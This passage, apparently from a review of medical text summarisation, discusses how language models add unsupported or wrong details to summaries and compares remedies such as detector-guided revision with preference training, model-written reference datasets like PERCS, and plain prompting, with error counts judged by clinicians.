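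This system writes every sentence from one or more source sentences, so it has no obvious place for a currency statement that isn't in the source. But a rephrased sentence can still gain a detail, and Bakker and Kamps did not count hallucinations. In the one pair of outputs they print, about folic acid for poor circulation in the legs, the ordinary model changed a confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.11 into the impossible "1.04 to 0.11", while the planned version left the interval out.

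### Training on preferences

All of these methods still teach a model to imitate references. Seethakantha and colleagues instead built their training data from a model's own summaries of hospital stays:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes a summary from the short account of the stay.
2. A detector marks passages that the account does not seem to support.
3. The same model revises its summary. The prompt tells it to remove or correct marked passages that are wrong and keep those that are right.
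4. The detector checks the new version, and the cycle repeats until it finds nothing more or reaches a limit.
5. The revised summary becomes the preferred text and the first one the rejected text, for the kind of direct preference optimisation that Banerjee and colleagues used on radiology reports.

This process uses no summaries written by clinicians, so the model cannot learn their habit of adding facts from elsewhere in the record. After training, the model no longer needs the detector or the repeated revisions.

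The researchers tried two detectors. One, MedCAT, links medical terms in both texts to standard vocabularies and flags those missing from the source. The other is a language model prompted with Hegselmann and colleagues' annotation guidelines. Clinicians counted the errors blind, as before.

| Method | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
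| Revision with MedCAT | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Revision with the prompted detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Preference training on MedCAT revisions | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Preference training roughly halved the errors, whereas finetuning the same model on clinicians' references had raised them to 57. Clinicians rated the preference-trained model's summaries higher for relevance than the prompted ones (3.90 compared with 3.23 out of 5), so the model does not seem to have avoided errors by leaving out important information. Because people counted the errors, this result is more convincing than one where the same software selects the training data and scores the output.

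The types of error are puzzling, though, because the model cannot simply have copied the strengths and weaknesses of the revisions. Revision with MedCAT nearly eliminated contradictions but left slightly more unsupported items than before. The model trained on such revisions produced a third as many unsupported items but no fewer contradictions.

One possible reason is that the revision prompt also asks for important missing facts, and each added fact could introduce a new error. If those errors vary from case to case while flagged terms are consistently removed, preference training may mainly teach the model to remove those terms. Chance could also explain part of the pattern, since the counts are small. Seethakantha and colleagues label the 15 as the result of their best variant. If they chose that variant using these same counts, it would probably do worse on new cases.

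The gain also depended on the model. Errors fell from 26 to 13 for a smaller Llama, but only from 15 to 13 for Google's Gemma-3-4B. A single clinician counted the errors for these two models, so their totals aren't comparable with those in the table.

### What a weak detector can still teach

It may seem odd that this works, because an entity check much like MedCAT's did very badly at finding the unsupported passages in doctors' discharge instructions.

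False alarms may do limited harm here because the model is prompted to check each flag against the source. Preference training can also work with some bad pairs, as long as the revised summary is usually the better one. Revision without any detector did not reduce the total, which suggests that even unreliable flags help the model find what to revise.

A detector's consistent mistakes are more dangerous than its random ones. If it regularly flags lay synonyms for terms in the source, the preferred summaries will contain more jargon, and the model will learn to use more jargon. If it regularly misses one kind of error, both the preferred and rejected texts will contain that error, and training will do little to remove it. Seethakantha and colleagues acknowledge both risks and suggest combining detectors.

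The choice of detector would matter especially for search dates. GPT-4 did not recognise the dates in Cochrane references as unsupported, so a preference method that relied on it could leave the currency statement unchanged. A simple search for dates absent from the source would catch nearly all of them. MedCAT might miss them, since a date isn't a medical concept.

### References written by language models

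Developers can also have a language model write the references from the stored source. The model then has no access to the full review or the rest of the patient's record, which removes the main cause of the mismatch. Anything it adds comes from its general knowledge or is invented. Unsupported content may therefore be rarer in these references than in those written by clinicians, but more often false, because clinicians' additions are usually true.

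*PERCS* (Salvi, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset built this way. GPT-4 wrote four summaries of each of 500 biomedical abstracts, for laypeople, pre-medical students, researchers in other fields and medical experts. Two physicians then checked and corrected all 2,000. The paper lists 11 types of error that a model might make, including contradictions, invented content, wrong definitions, misleading synonyms, false background and conclusions stronger than the evidence.

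The paper does not report how many errors of each type the physicians found, which would have been the most useful figure for anyone planning to train on uncorrected drafts. On a sample of 420 sentences, the two physicians agreed almost perfectly about the errors (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.99, where 1 is perfect). This is surprisingly high, given that the two medical students who marked discharge instructions agreed on only about half of their items. The physicians had the easier task, labelling whole sentences rather than marking exact words, but this probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

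Correction did not make every summary fully faithful. Readers from each audience rated 50 of the final versions, and faithfulness averaged 5.0 out of 5 for the lay summaries but 4.3 for those written for pre-medical students.

Some errors in model-written text are hard to see. Salvi and colleagues also had newer models summarise the abstracts, and they praise a lay summary by GPT-4o for keeping the original meaning. The abstract describes pregabalin, an antiepileptic drug, as a treatment for seizures and some kinds of chronic pain, including fibromyalgia. But a sentence in GPT-4o's summary extends the use for pain to antiepileptic drugs in general. Every term in that sentence occurs in the abstract, so an entity check would miss the error.

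Asking a model to criticise and revise its own summary may not reduce unsupported information. Revision lowered the SummaC scores of the lay summaries for all four models that Salvi and colleagues tested. SummaC is a weak measure of support, but in the hospital study, revision without a detector also left slightly more errors than before. Lee and colleagues had more success with prompts that named particular kinds of error, so the instructions may matter more than the number of rounds of revision.

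### Prompting without references

A developer can avoid the noise in references completely by not training on them, which may be the simplest choice for a capable model, but the model can still hallucinate. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes unsupported content as a continuing problem for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. In the hospital study, GPT-5 made more errors than the much smaller Llama model, although clinicians rated GPT-5's summaries as more relevant. These models are no longer current, and newer ones may well do better.

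Prompted models can also fail at simplification, the task the references were meant to teach. Joseph and colleagues had GPT-3 simplify sentences from Cochrane abstracts without any training pairs. Its output was comparatively accurate but often not simple enough, because it copied so much of the technical wording. Flan-T5, a smaller model, made many more factual errors when it wrote in languages other than English.
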